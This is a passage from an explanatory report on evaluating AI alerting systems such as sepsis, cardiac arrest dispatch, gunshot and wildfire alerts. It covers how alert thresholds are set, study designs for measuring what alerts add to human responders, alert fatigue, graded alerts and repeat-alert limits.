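Omnilert and the school system do the work of reviewing false alarms, but Allen suffered most of the harm from this one. He is now in therapy and avoids the benches where police detained him. In Chicago, those harmed included residents whom officers stopped and 911 callers who waited longer. Such people rarely have a say in setting the threshold. In its account of the incident, Baltimore County Public Schools does not give the software's threshold or say who chose it.

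If the organisation that sets the alert threshold counts only its own losses from false alarms, it will probably set the threshold too low. Suppose a false alarm does one unit of harm to the operator, in lost staff time, and nine units to other people, while a miss does 100 units. If the operator weighed only its staff time against the harm from a miss, it would send an alert whenever the probability of a real event exceeded about 1%. If it also counted the harm that false alarms do to other people, the threshold would be about 9%. The operator could instead set the threshold too high if it bore the losses from false alarms but little of the harm from misses.

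The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the Kenwood students, recommends on its page *Omnilert* publishing errors and outcomes and giving families and students a say in whether and how schools use these systems. It also recommends that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone, and that officers know when a report came from an AI alert. With these last three measures, a cancellation could stop an armed response even if the person who called the police never saw the cancellation.

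## How to test the AI and the responder together

An operator can't tell from a model's sensitivity and specificity alone whether it will help responders act on more emergencies. Finding out requires comparing how responders perform with and without the alerts. Several common mistakes in that comparison make alerts look more useful than they are.

### Why accuracy does not predict joint performance

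In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that measured how well people and an AI each did alone and how well they did together. One group of researchers used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
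| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On two tasks where the AI was equally accurate, people working with the AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on the other. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Across all the experiments, pairs of a person and an AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. Adding the AI improved performance by 0.46 where people were better alone, but adding people reduced performance by 0.54 where the AI was better alone.

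In October 2026, the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (by 0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The update excludes simple predictive models, so the 2024 analysis applies more closely to most alerting systems.

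Neither analysis applies directly to emergencies. In most decision experiments, people see the AI's answer for every case, while a responder sees only the alerts. Deciding whether the AI or the responder is better alone also requires a single measure of performance. Copenhagen's software found more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did but raised more false alarms, so which was better depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. An operator can compare the responder alone, the AI alone and the pair by calculating the net benefit of each, counting the responder's actions instead of the alerts.

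Feedback on outcomes may also affect how well the AI and the responder work together. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 2024 data. Pairs tended to do better than the better partner working alone when people received both the AI's explanations and feedback on the outcome, but worse when they received explanations without feedback. Many responders never learn how a case ended, so adding reasons to an alert may not help them much.

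### Evaluations without random assignment

Retrospective validation runs the model on past records to measure its errors. If the records include responders' decisions, it also gives an upper limit on added detection, which is the number of events that responders act on because of an alert and would otherwise have missed or found later. For example, if responders missed 250 of 1,000 events and the model flags 120 of those 250, alerts could prevent at most 120 misses. The real number could be much lower, because past records don't show how responders would have reacted to the alerts. The model's scores may also reflect what clinicians had already done, as they did with Epic's sepsis model.

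In a silent trial, the model runs on live data and logs its alerts without showing them to responders. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting a kidney obstruction in infants. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance, when researchers ran it silently on new patients. The mix of patient ages and of left and right kidneys affected had changed, and so had the image format. After the researchers corrected for these problems, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further silent tests.

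Silent running also shows how many alerts staff would receive and whether the alerts would arrive in time. If responders acted before 70% of the logged true alerts, alerts could have sped up the response to at most 30% of those events. But hospitals run and assess silent trials in very different ways, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review from the same year, also found no standard method.

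A before-and-after comparison is the simplest way to include the responder, but anything else that changed at the same time can affect the result. *Do higher alarm thresholds for arterial blood pressure lead to less perioperative hypotension?* compared 4,222 patients treated before and after a hospital set its monitors to warn anaesthetists at a less severe drop in blood pressure. On average, the share of low readings did not change. The risk of having at least one seriously low reading was 16% lower after the change, but low pressure became more common in procedures where it was already common. The researchers suggest that anaesthetists may have switched off an alarm that sounded too often, but the comparison can't distinguish this from a difference between the two groups of patients.

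Researchers can also compare cases just above the alert threshold with cases just below it, which should be similar except for the alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this method, called regression discontinuity, to evaluate an alert sent at a score of 65. The study used each patient's highest score before care escalated, so patients whose care escalated immediately after the alert stayed just above 65, while other patients' scores could keep rising. This could exaggerate the effect. The method also provides little information about patients with scores far from the threshold, such as 40 or 90.

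### Randomising sites or alerts

A trial can introduce the alerts at one site after another in random order, as the SCREEN trial did, so that the keenest or best-run sites don't all go first. This design covers everything that happens at a site, including false alarms and cases without an alert, so it can detect whether staff become less watchful. But researchers still have to separate the effect of the alerts from other changes over time, and with only a few sites, one unusual site can dominate the result.

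Randomly showing or suppressing each alert prevents changes over time from biasing the comparison, because both groups contain cases from the same days and the same staff. Trials more often randomise people. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials of algorithms that assist human decisions. Researchers randomised individual decisions in 19% of them and decision-makers in 69%. Three-quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used written cases.

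Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, applied this design to bail hearings in Wisconsin. A judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when it was visible and 69.9% when it was hidden, but seeing it did not make the decisions more accurate. Measuring only compliance would have made the algorithm look successful. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that only one judge took part.

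The bail study also had to deal with the selective labels problem: a decision can prevent anyone from seeing the information needed to judge it. For example, if a doctor treats a patient who then stays well, nobody knows whether the treatment was necessary. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that random assignment still lets researchers estimate the difference in errors between the groups. The invented figures below show why.

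| Per 1,000 patients | Alert suppressed | Alert shown |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 100 | 130 |
| Untreated, became seriously ill | 20 | 12 |
| Untreated, stayed well | 880 | 858 |

Because patients were assigned at random, about the same number in each group would have stayed well without treatment. The alert group has 22 fewer such patients among those it left untreated, so it must have 22 more among those it treated. The alerts prevented 8 misses but led to 22 more unnecessary treatments. That is worthwhile if a miss is at least 2.75 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. This calculation assumes that the alert affects patients only through the decision to treat.

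### Randomising the threshold

Showing or suppressing every alert tests the system at one threshold. To choose between two thresholds, an operator can randomly show or suppress only the alerts that the lower threshold would trigger and the higher one would not. Statisticians call this a tie-breaker design. *Multivariate Tie-breaker Designs* (2022) explains that everyone above an upper cutoff gets the treatment, nobody below a lower cutoff does, and researchers randomise those in between.

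In the invented system, the upper cutoff would be the threshold from setting B, and the lower cutoff would be the threshold from setting A. Per 100,000 cases, the system would send all 1,195 alerts that B would send and a random half of the 2,625 that only A would send. This is easier to defend ethically than randomly suppressing alerts of any strength, because responders still receive the strongest warnings. A wider gap between the cutoffs yields more information but means withholding more alerts that would have been useful.

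Testing is difficult because only 150 of the 2,625 disputed cases are real events. If responders would act on 75% of those real events without an alert and 85% with one, a trial would need about 250 real events in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would require about 330,000 cases in total, which would take two and a half years at a service with 130,000 cases a year.

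A tie-breaker trial also doesn't give responders the mix of real and false alerts they would see under either threshold. During the trial, 31% of alerts would be real, compared with 22% under A and 59% under B. Raji and Liu argue that such design choices change the behaviour under study. In their models, people follow recommendations more when they see them often, but less when the system flags too many cases or makes too many visible mistakes.

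The operator can avoid this by randomly assigning whole sites or groups of staff to A or B for several months. That tests the choice the operator has to make and includes the effects of any alert fatigue, but it needs more sites or staff. Raji and Liu discuss a two-level version, in which researchers randomise the share of cases that show a recommendation in each group, and then randomise which cases within the group show one.

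Operators usually rely on less formal tests. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how the clinic operator Penda adjusted a language model that rated clinicians' decisions red, yellow or green. In live testing, setting the threshold too low immediately produced too many warnings, which clinicians could begin to ignore. Such a test can quickly rule out an unworkable threshold, but it can't show which of two tolerable ones would catch more errors.

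### Mistakes in the analysis

Even a randomised trial hides the system's downsides if it analyses only true alerts. In a hypothetical trial, the system shows 500 alerts and suppresses another 500.

| Responders act on | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 true alerts in each group | 85 | 75 |
| 400 false alerts in each group | 140 | 20 |

The first row alone suggests a clear benefit, but the two rows together show that responders made 12 more unnecessary responses for each additional event they acted on. The published Copenhagen comparison contains only the equivalent of the first row.

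Crediting the system with events that responders would have found anyway is also misleading. Suppose responders act on 800 of setting A's 850 true alerts, but would have found 720 of those 800 events without the AI. The operator could report 800 emergencies "detected with AI", although the AI added only 80. Setting A raises about 37 false alarms for each event it adds, compared with 3.5 for each true alert.

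Comparing heeded alerts with ignored ones, as the main study of TREWS did, can show a benefit where none exists, because the two groups of patients may differ in their risk of death. Wang and Baiocchi describe a better way to estimate the effect of an alert that changes a treatment decision. Suppose staff treat 70% of patients when an alert is visible and 50% when the system suppresses it. The alert then changes the decision for 20% of patients. If mortality is 2 percentage points lower in the group with visible alerts, each changed decision lowers the risk of death by 10 points on average (2 ÷ 0.20). This assumes that an alert never makes anyone less likely to treat, and that it helps only by changing the decision. If it also speeds up treatment that patients would have received anyway, 10 points is too high.

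When the same staff handle both shown and suppressed alerts, the two groups of cases can influence each other. Suppose dispatchers recognise 75% of cardiac arrests before a system is introduced and 85% when they see an alert. If the alerts also teach them what to listen for, they might recognise 81% when the system suppresses the alert. The trial would then find a benefit of 4 percentage points instead of 10. The Copenhagen team foresaw part of this problem and asked, in the trial's registration on MedPath, whether any improvement would come from the alerts or from dispatchers' greater focus on cardiac arrest. Randomising alerts measures the effect of seeing an alert but misses any change in focus that affects every call.

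Alert fatigue biases the result in the opposite direction, because staff who see only half of the alerts tire less. Wang and Baiocchi calculate the bias for a simple case in which the system makes a recommendation for every decision. Suppose 75% of its recommendations are correct, and fatigue would eventually reduce agreement with them by 5 percentage points if staff saw them all. If staff see half, agreement falls by only 2.5 points, so it is 2.5 points higher in the trial than it would be if they saw every recommendation. Following a recommendation is right 75% of the time and wrong 25%, so the trial overstates the increase in correct decisions by 1.25 points.

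Successful treatment can make a correct alert look false. Suppose a system sends 400 alerts a month, and 100 are for patients who would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat them all promptly and prevent 60 of the deteriorations. The records show 40 deteriorations after 400 alerts, so the apparent PPV is 10% instead of 25%. The operator might raise the threshold in response, even though the PPV looks low only because treatment succeeded. A model retrained on these records could also learn to give such patients low scores.

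Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) warn in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that checking the model only on untreated patients doesn't solve this, because most of them had low scores. Suppressing a random 5% of alerts would give an unbiased estimate, but in this example about three more patients would deteriorate each month. It is safer to have clinicians review a sample of charts as they stood when the alert arrived and judge whether the patient needed attention. The problem mainly affects predictions, because an event that has already happened, such as a cardiac arrest, stays in the records even if the patient survives.

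### What to measure

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Added detection | Events that responders act on with the system, minus those they would act on without it, plus any they act on sooner |
| Action on true and false alerts | The share of each that leads to action, compared with the share when the system suppresses the alert |
| Time to action | Time from the start of the call or event, not from the alert |
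| Misses when the system is silent | Events with no alert that responders also miss, before and after the system's introduction or across randomised sites |
| Workload | Alerts per person per shift, and the time that each one takes, including screening |
| Harm from false responses | Unnecessary treatments, searches or dispatches, and delays for other people |
| Change over months | Each of the measures above, by how long the responder has had the alerts |

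Average time to action can mislead if it covers only events that responders recognised. Suppose they recognise 90 events in an average of 60 seconds without alerts. With alerts, they recognise the same 90 just as fast, plus 5 difficult ones in an average of 180 seconds. The overall average rises to 66 seconds, although no response became slower. Reporting the share of all events that responders act on within one, two and three minutes avoids this problem.

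Events that trigger no alert are hard to find because they are rare. Under setting A, 0.16% of cases without an alert are events, so reviewing 1,000 of these cases at random would turn up one or two. Checking an outside record, such as a cardiac arrest registry or a list of fires, is more efficient. Where no such record exists, reviewers can check a larger share of cases that scored just below the threshold than of lower-scoring cases, and weight the results accordingly. If they check one case in 10 from just below the threshold, each miss they find represents about 10.

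Of the 274 trials Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 examined how repeated exposure to the algorithm changed its effect. They propose a design in which some staff always receive the alerts, some never do, and others start or stop receiving them at random times. The figures below are an invented result for the sixth month.

| Staff | Events recognised |
|---|---|
| Never had alerts | 75% |
| Just received alerts for the first time | 85% |
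| Have had alerts since the start | 79% |
| Had alerts until now, then lost them | 72% |

The alerts produce an immediate gain of 10 percentage points, but this shrinks to 4 after six months of exposure. Staff who lose the alerts do 3 points worse than those who never had them, which suggests they have lost some skill or become less watchful. An operator would want to know this before a server failure stops the alerts. Interviews and separate figures for true and false alerts could help show whether the benefit shrank because staff ignored the alerts or relied on them too much.

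This design needs many people. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing over-reliance, it needed at least 175 to 3,700 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising each decision, depending on how strongly past exposure affected them. In the simulations of alert fatigue, it needed more than 5,800 even when past exposure had the strongest effect. A centre with 50 dispatchers would probably do better to randomise each alert, accept some bias, and check separately whether responses change over the months.

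### Recording the responder's judgement first

A responder's judgement just before an alert is direct evidence of what the alert adds. In Copenhagen, trained evaluators listened to emergency calls about confirmed cardiac arrests and noted when the dispatcher recognised the arrest, without knowing which dispatchers had been shown an alert. This method took none of the dispatchers' time, but it works only when responders say enough to reveal what they are thinking.

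Otherwise, the system can briefly delay the alert and show the responder one question, such as "Do you suspect sepsis?", with the answers yes, no and unsure. It saves the answer and the time, shows the alert, and then logs what the responder does. If a responder answers no and then acts on the alert, the alert probably caused that response, which is an added detection if the alert was true and an unnecessary response if it was false.

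If the question appears only before alerts, responders will soon treat it as an alert. Asking it on all of Copenhagen's roughly 130,000 emergency calls a year would avoid this, but at five seconds each it would take about 180 hours of dispatchers' time. Asking it on a random tenth of calls, whatever the software's score, would take about 18 hours and include about 70 cardiac arrests that the software flags.

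The alert for each of those arrests would also reach the dispatcher five seconds late. If survival falls by 10% a minute, that delay reduces the patient's chance of surviving by a little under 1%. The delay matters much less for sepsis, where a nurse could answer when opening the chart, or for smoke, where a screener could judge the image before seeing the software's red box.

Asking responders for a judgement before they see an alert can also change the judgement they give afterwards. They may be reluctant to reverse an answer they have just recorded, or may improve it by looking again. The operator can measure the benefit of a second look by asking some responders the question twice without showing them an alert in between.

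### Reporting guidelines

DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, is a reporting guideline for small, early evaluations of medical AI in live care. Its 27-item checklist covers safety, clinical usefulness and human factors. Under the guideline, researchers should report how often users agreed with the AI, why they departed from its advice, and how their use of it changed as they learned.

CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds 14 items to the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. Researchers should describe the instructions and skills that users need, and any human involvement in handling the input data. According to RAPS, they should also explain how the AI's output contributed to decisions and report any analysis of its errors. For an alerting system, they should state the threshold, who saw the alert and what those people were supposed to do. CONSORT-AI covers reporting rather than design, so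 a trial can follow it and still compare only cases where the alert was true.

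## How the cases compare, and what they imply for the threshold

No organisation in the table below reports starting from an explicit cost ratio. Most of those that explained their choice capped misses or workload. "Not given" means the evaluations discussed above don't include the figure, although it may exist elsewhere.

| System | Event and base rate | Who set the threshold, and how | Screening step |
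|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen call software | Cardiac arrest, 0.7% of calls | Not given | None |
| ALERTCalifornia | Wildfire smoke, not given | Supplier, apparently by capping workload | Command centre staff |
| Epic's first model, Michigan | Sepsis, 6.6% of hospitalisations | Hospital committee, within the supplier's suggested range | None |
| TREWS | Sepsis, 2.1% of visits | Developers, by capping misses | None |
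| COMPOSER | Sepsis, not given | Developers, by capping misses | Nurse |
| Intermountain | Severe sepsis, 0.4% of visits | Clinicians and developers, by capping false alerts, with a target for misses | Alert goes to the charge nurse |
| Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor | Deterioration on a ward, not given | Working group and hospitals, by capping workload | Remote nurse |
| Duke's Sepsis Watch | Sepsis, not given | Hospital team, by capping workload | Rapid response nurse |
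| Omnilert, Baltimore County | Gun at a school, not given | Not given | Company staff, then school safety staff |
| ShotSpotter | Gunfire, not given | Not given | Company reviewer |

Kaiser came closest to using a cost ratio, because its clinicians agreed on how many patients they would evaluate for each one who deteriorated. The report on the pilot gives Kaiser's threshold as 8% risk, while *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) gives it as 5%.

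| System | Sensitivity | PPV | How often responders acted | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen call software | 85% | 18% | Recognised 93% of arrests with the alert shown, 90.5% with it suppressed | No significant change in recognition or speed (randomised) |
| ALERTCalifornia | Not given | Not given | Not given | First to detect 636 fires in 2024; effect on damage not given |
| Epic's first model | 33% | 12% | Acknowledged 13% of Epic alerts at one health system | Antibiotics 42 minutes sooner in a trial that also notified a pharmacist (randomised) |
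| TREWS | 82% | 25% | Evaluated 89% of alerts and confirmed 67% of the true ones | Mortality 3.3 points lower after prompt confirmation (not randomised) |
| COMPOSER | 80% (target) | 20% in earlier tests | Nurses passed on about 55% | Mortality 1.9 points below forecast (not randomised) |
| Intermountain | 76% | 6% | Not given | Not given |
| Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor | 25% | About 8 to 10% | Not given | Risk of death 16% lower (mostly not randomised) |
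| Duke's Sepsis Watch | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Omnilert, Baltimore County | Not given | Under 1% of forwarded alerts required police | Not given | Not given |
| ShotSpotter | 50% of incidents with a person shot (Durham) | Disputed | Chicago sent officers to each alert | Faster arrival, no clear fall in shootings, slower response to other calls |

Sensitivity does not reliably predict the outcomes in the last column. Copenhagen's alerts changed little, while deaths fell at Kaiser's hospitals, which used a far less sensitive system. The Kaiser study was mostly not randomised, so the contrast may be exaggerated. Such a contrast could still arise because developers often choose thresholds from past records without considering the intervention that the alert will trigger, as *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected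 reduction* explains.

### Adding the responder to settings A and B

If responders act on every alert, setting A of the invented system, with 85% sensitivity, leads to action on more events than setting B, with 70%. Suppose instead that they act on 60% of A's true alerts and 90% of B's, and do nothing without an alert. Out of 1,000 events, responders then act on 510 with A and 630 with B. A would do better than B only if they acted on more than about 74% of A's true alerts (630 ÷ 850).

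A 60% response rate is plausible for a system like A. TREWS had a similar PPV, and clinicians confirmed 67% of its true alerts. The 90% rate for B is more of a guess, because no hospital system in the table has a PPV near B's 59%.

The extra sensitivity can also require many more alerts. In *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, each 10-point increase in sensitivity multiplied the number of alerts by about 1.8. Suppose a hospital's staff act on 90% of true alerts, and the hospital raises sensitivity from 60% to 70%. Staff would have to handle almost twice as many alerts, and if they then acted on fewer than 77% of the true ones, they would respond to fewer events than before.

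Most responders also find some events without help, and, as in Copenhagen, the software tends to detect these events too. Suppose responders would find on their own 80% of the 700 events that trigger an alert under both settings, but just 40% of the 150 that trigger an alert only under A. The 60% and 90% now apply to alerts about events that the responder would otherwise miss.

| Per 1,000 events | Setting A | Setting B |
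|---|---|---|
| Trigger an alert | 850 | 700 |
| Responder would find anyway | 620 | 560 |
| Responder would otherwise miss | 230 | 140 |
| Share of those on which the responder acts | 60% | 90% |
| Added detection | 138 | 126 |

The ranking reverses again because, without alerts, responders would miss most of A's extra events. A now does better at any response rate above 55%. If responders would also find 80% of the extra 150 events unaided, A would add only 102 and B would stay ahead.

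In general:

Added detection = events × sensitivity × share of alerted events not found unaided × chance that the responder acts on the alert

The last factor covers only events that the responder would otherwise miss, so using an overall compliance rate for it usually overestimates the benefit. In the trial by Blomberg and colleagues, dispatchers without an alert missed 9.5% of the cardiac arrests that the software flagged, and showing the alert seems to have prevented about 27% of those misses. With 85% sensitivity, the product is only about 22 added detections per 1,000 arrests, and the trial's results are also consistent with no added detections.

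The expression leaves out false alarms and the time saved on events that responders would have found later. In the last table, A adds 12 more detections than B but raises 2,475 more false alarms, or about 206 for each additional detection. When responders acted on every alert and found nothing by themselves, A raised only 16.5 more false alarms for each additional detection. An operator could therefore agree that A detects more and still reasonably choose B.

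### Why the cases differ

Responders can check almost every alert when each check takes seconds. Command centre staff can compare a smoke image with images from other cameras, so a low PPV won't necessarily make them miss many fires. A nurse who has to read a chart and telephone a doctor spends much more time on each alert.

The effort needed to respond to an alert also matters. The review *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (2026) finds that the systems with proven benefits were tied to one action that someone could take immediately. Examples include software that predicts a drop in blood pressure during surgery, which an anaesthetist can treat at once, and software that marks suspicious areas on the screen during a colonoscopy. Sepsis alerts, which several people may have to interpret and pass on, had more variable results. However, only 13 of the reviewed records (4.7%) reported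 verified measures of workflow, so there is little direct evidence of why some systems worked better. Copenhagen's alert also called for immediate action, but this was a full emergency response, and dispatchers already recognised most of the arrests.

The responder's own skill limits what an alert can add. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best detection score (*d*′) that a person and a yes-or-no alert can achieve together. If each scores 1 alone, the pair can reach about 1.3. If the alert scores only 0.5, the pair can reach 1.08. If the alert scores 2, the pair can reach 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. A close approximation is:

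*d*′ of the pair = √(*d*′ of the person² + *d*′ of the alert² − 0.3 × *d*′ of the person × *d*′ of the alert)

Pairing a person with an alert helps most when the two are about equally good. When one is much better than the other, a small error in how much the person trusts the alert can make the pair perform worse than the better of the two alone. Trusting a poor alert too much does harm, while trusting it too little does almost none. Too little trust is the greater danger when the alert is very good.

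The published error rates give a *d*′ of about 3.4 for Copenhagen's dispatchers and about 3.0 for the software, so the model would predict a worthwhile gain. But the model assumes that the two have independent information, and here both used the same call audio. It also assumes that the person gives the alert the right weight, and the dispatchers apparently gave it too little.

The cases also differ in how much time responders have. Kaiser's 12-hour predictions give two nurses time to examine the evidence, whereas a dispatcher has seconds. An alert can also come too late to help. At a children's intensive care unit in Michigan, alerts often arrived after staff had identified severe sepsis, according to *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*.

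Findings differ on what responders do when they have too little time. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites work in which people at full capacity stop responding to recommendations, and other work in which they follow recommendations too readily to save effort. An operator therefore can't assume which way a busy team will err.

It also matters whom the errors affect. Michigan's nurses could get Epic's alerts paused, but people whom police stop after a false alert have no comparable influence.

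### Graded alerts

Changing the threshold is only one way to increase added detection. A graded version of the invented system, for example, could use both thresholds. It would send a red alert for the 1,195 cases above B's threshold (59% of them real) and an amber alert for the other 2,625 cases above A's (5.7% real). If responders who act only on alerts respond to 90% of the true red alerts and 30% of the true amber ones, they reach 675 events, more than under A or B.

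This gain is fragile because it depends on how responders react to the extra alerts. The amber level adds 45 events and 2,475 false alarms. If the false alarms reduced the response to true red alerts below 84%, responders would reach more events with B alone. If responders matched their response rate to the amber alerts' PPV, the amber level would add only about nine events. Some responders might also ignore amber alerts, and a single, stricter threshold would then achieve the same with fewer interruptions.

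Scores from real systems can separate strong alerts from weak ones. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), the share of true alerts rose from 25% for the weakest to 66% for the strongest. That test used past records, so it did not show whether clinicians would respond differently to strong and weak alerts.

*Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* describes another way to create two levels. The system issues a warning whenever the hourly probability passes 0.5, and an alert only after several warnings within a set period. Warnings had a sensitivity of 93.1% and a specificity of 80.1%, while alerts had a sensitivity of 88.2% and a specificity of 96.8%. The reported PPVs of 82% for warnings and 96% for alerts imply that about half of the test patients had sepsis, which helps explain why they are far higher than those of other sepsis systems.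 At the 2.1% base rate of the TREWS hospitals, the same error rates would give PPVs of about 9% and 37%.

Clinicians treated red and amber alerts differently in a European trial of remote monitoring, *Real time remote symptom monitoring during chemotherapy for cancer*. Patients reported their symptoms, and clinicians had 30 minutes to view a red alert and eight hours to view an amber one. They met these targets for 85% of red alerts and 95% of amber ones, and referred about 35% of red alerts to acute oncology services, compared with 14% of amber ones. Since no group received single-level alerts, these figures don't show whether grading improved the response.

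A small experiment found that graded alerts can worsen performance. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, asked 18 graduate students to look for forbidden items in images of bags. The system gave them either two messages, "Danger" and "Safe", or four, adding "Warning" and "Possible safe". The two formats did not differ significantly when the system was right 70% or 80% of the time. When it was right 90% of the time, students with four messages had an average *d*′ of 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the system alone. With two messages, they did about 11% better than the system.

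Each reliability level had only six students, and 30% of the bags contained a forbidden item, so the result may not apply to rare emergencies. Still, it suggests that staff using a highly accurate system may not benefit from seeing its uncertainty.

### Displayed probabilities

A displayed probability gives the responder finer information than a colour. Under setting A, one alert might have a 6% chance of being real and another 90%, and a responder who sees the figure can weigh it against other evidence. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated. Showing 90% on an image of a crisp packet could make automation bias worse.

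Some evidence suggests that doctors can use such figures. *Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* describes a study by Choi and colleagues of a model that predicts bacteria in the blood. Emergency doctors diagnosed patients significantly better when they saw the model's risk estimates and how uncertain those estimates were. However, they were already assessing these patients and were not responding to an interruption. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a calibrated confidence display for staff who investigate cyberattacks, but leaves testing it with professional analysts to future work.

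Showing where the problem is may help more than showing how likely it is. Meyer and Kuchar describe an experiment in which people looked for a longer line among 16 lines arranged in four groups. An aid helped only when it showed which group to look at. The red box on a wildfire image shows responders where to look, while Copenhagen's alert did not point to anything in the call.

When there are too many alerts to check, a list ranked by score might work better than a threshold. In *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025), reviewers who faced thousands of alerts a day abandoned them and inspected data by intuition, guided partly by what they had heard on the news. They also couldn't tell whether few alerts meant a calm day or a wrong threshold. With a ranked list, reviewers could start at the top and stop when they ran out of time. A ranked list suits work that can wait, but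 not a dispatcher in the middle of a call.

### Limits on repeat alerts

Hospitals can reduce interruptions without changing the threshold by muting repeat alerts about the same patient. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour pause after each alert from Epic's second model. This substantially reduced the number of alerts, but the PPV stayed low. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same pause, the model's AUROC fell almost to chance.

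*A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) reports a more favourable result for simple threshold rules in intensive care. It compared pauses of 2, 4, 6 and 12 hours using the F1 score, a kind of average of sensitivity and PPV that is high only when both are high. The score rose from 10.5% with a 2-hour pause to 34.3% with a 12-hour pause.

These results don't necessarily conflict. A long pause can raise F1 by removing many false repeats, even if it also blocks some useful late alerts. Neither F1 nor the AUROC accounts for how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. The longest pause in the comparison was 12 hours, so a longer one might have scored even higher. The children's warning system in *P-WIN deployment* also used a 12-hour pause, but it ran silently, so staff never experienced the pause's effect.

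A pause based only on time silences alerts for a rapidly worsening patient as long as for a stable one. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes an alternative that groups high scores into episodes. The first score above the threshold triggers an alert. The system alerts again only if the risk climbs well above its level at that first alert, and it limits how often these repeat alerts can occur. The episode ends only after the score has stayed below the threshold for some time, so a score hovering around the threshold doesn't trigger a new alert at every crossing.

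With this policy, an early false alarm is less likely to block a later true one. However, the published counts were made before scores were grouped into episodes, so they don't show how many alerts the policy would remove. The paper also warns developers not to present a drop in alerts as an improvement in the model, because the predictions are unchanged.

Some repeat alerts have nothing to do with the patient's risk. At the Michigan children's unit, follow-up alerts continued when nurses had not completed a screening form the way the software required. Routine respiratory treatments set off about 15% of the sepsis alerts. Fixing such faults is probably the best place to start, because it removes alerts with little loss of sensitivity.

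### A different recipient

Sending an alert to someone who has time to check it can make action more likely without changing the model. *Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis* attributes Kaiser's results partly to its dedicated monitoring teams and structured follow-up. The randomised trial of Epic's first model, in which a pharmacist also received the alert, provides stronger evidence that an alert can speed up treatment. But the comparison group had neither the visible alert nor the pharmacist notification, so the trial can't show how much the pharmacist contributed.

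Another option is to alert no one immediately. *From perception to response* (2026), a review of wearable monitors in hospitals, describes systems in which nurses look at trends at scheduled times instead of receiving alarms. This reduces interruptions but makes detection depend on whether nurses do these checks. It might suit deterioration over many hours, but it would be useless for cardiac arrest.

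The first recipient can also be another model. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026) tests software that withholds predictions it rates as likely to be wrong, and reports that this can improve the joint performance of clinicians and AI. The clinicians were simulated, and under one rule they accepted every prediction about patients who were elderly, were severely ill or had complex medical needs, and 20% of predictions about other patients. Real clinicians might change how often they accept predictions once they know that a second model has filtered them.

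Of these four remedies, changing who receives the alerts has the best evidence from live care, although most of that evidence comes from programmes that changed several things at once. This remedy is also the most expensive if the hospital has to hire more staff.

### Thresholds for responders who don't act on every alert

The operator can account for responders in the cost rule by counting only the benefit that an alert is likely to produce. Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, responders would miss 60% of the events without an alert, and they act on 60% of the alerts about those events. The expected benefit of a true alert is then 20 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 7.2 times the harm of a false alarm. This raises the threshold from 4.8% to 1 ÷ (1 + 7.2), or about 12%. The extra alerts from setting A, of which 5.7% are real, met the original threshold but fall below the new one.

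This calculation assumes that every false alert takes the same time, whether or not the responder acts on it. It also treats the response rate as fixed, although each extra alert may make responders less likely to act on all the others.

*When Less is More* (Li and Piri, 2025) includes that effect in a model of pharmacists who check warnings about prescriptions. Each warning adds to the pharmacist's fatigue, which makes a proper response to the next one less likely. According to a talk on this work, *When Less is More* (2026), the best policy starts with a high threshold and lowers it as fatigue builds up, because an earlier warning can reduce attention for more of the shift. A fixed threshold does nearly as well when the system is large enough, and staff would find it easier to understand.

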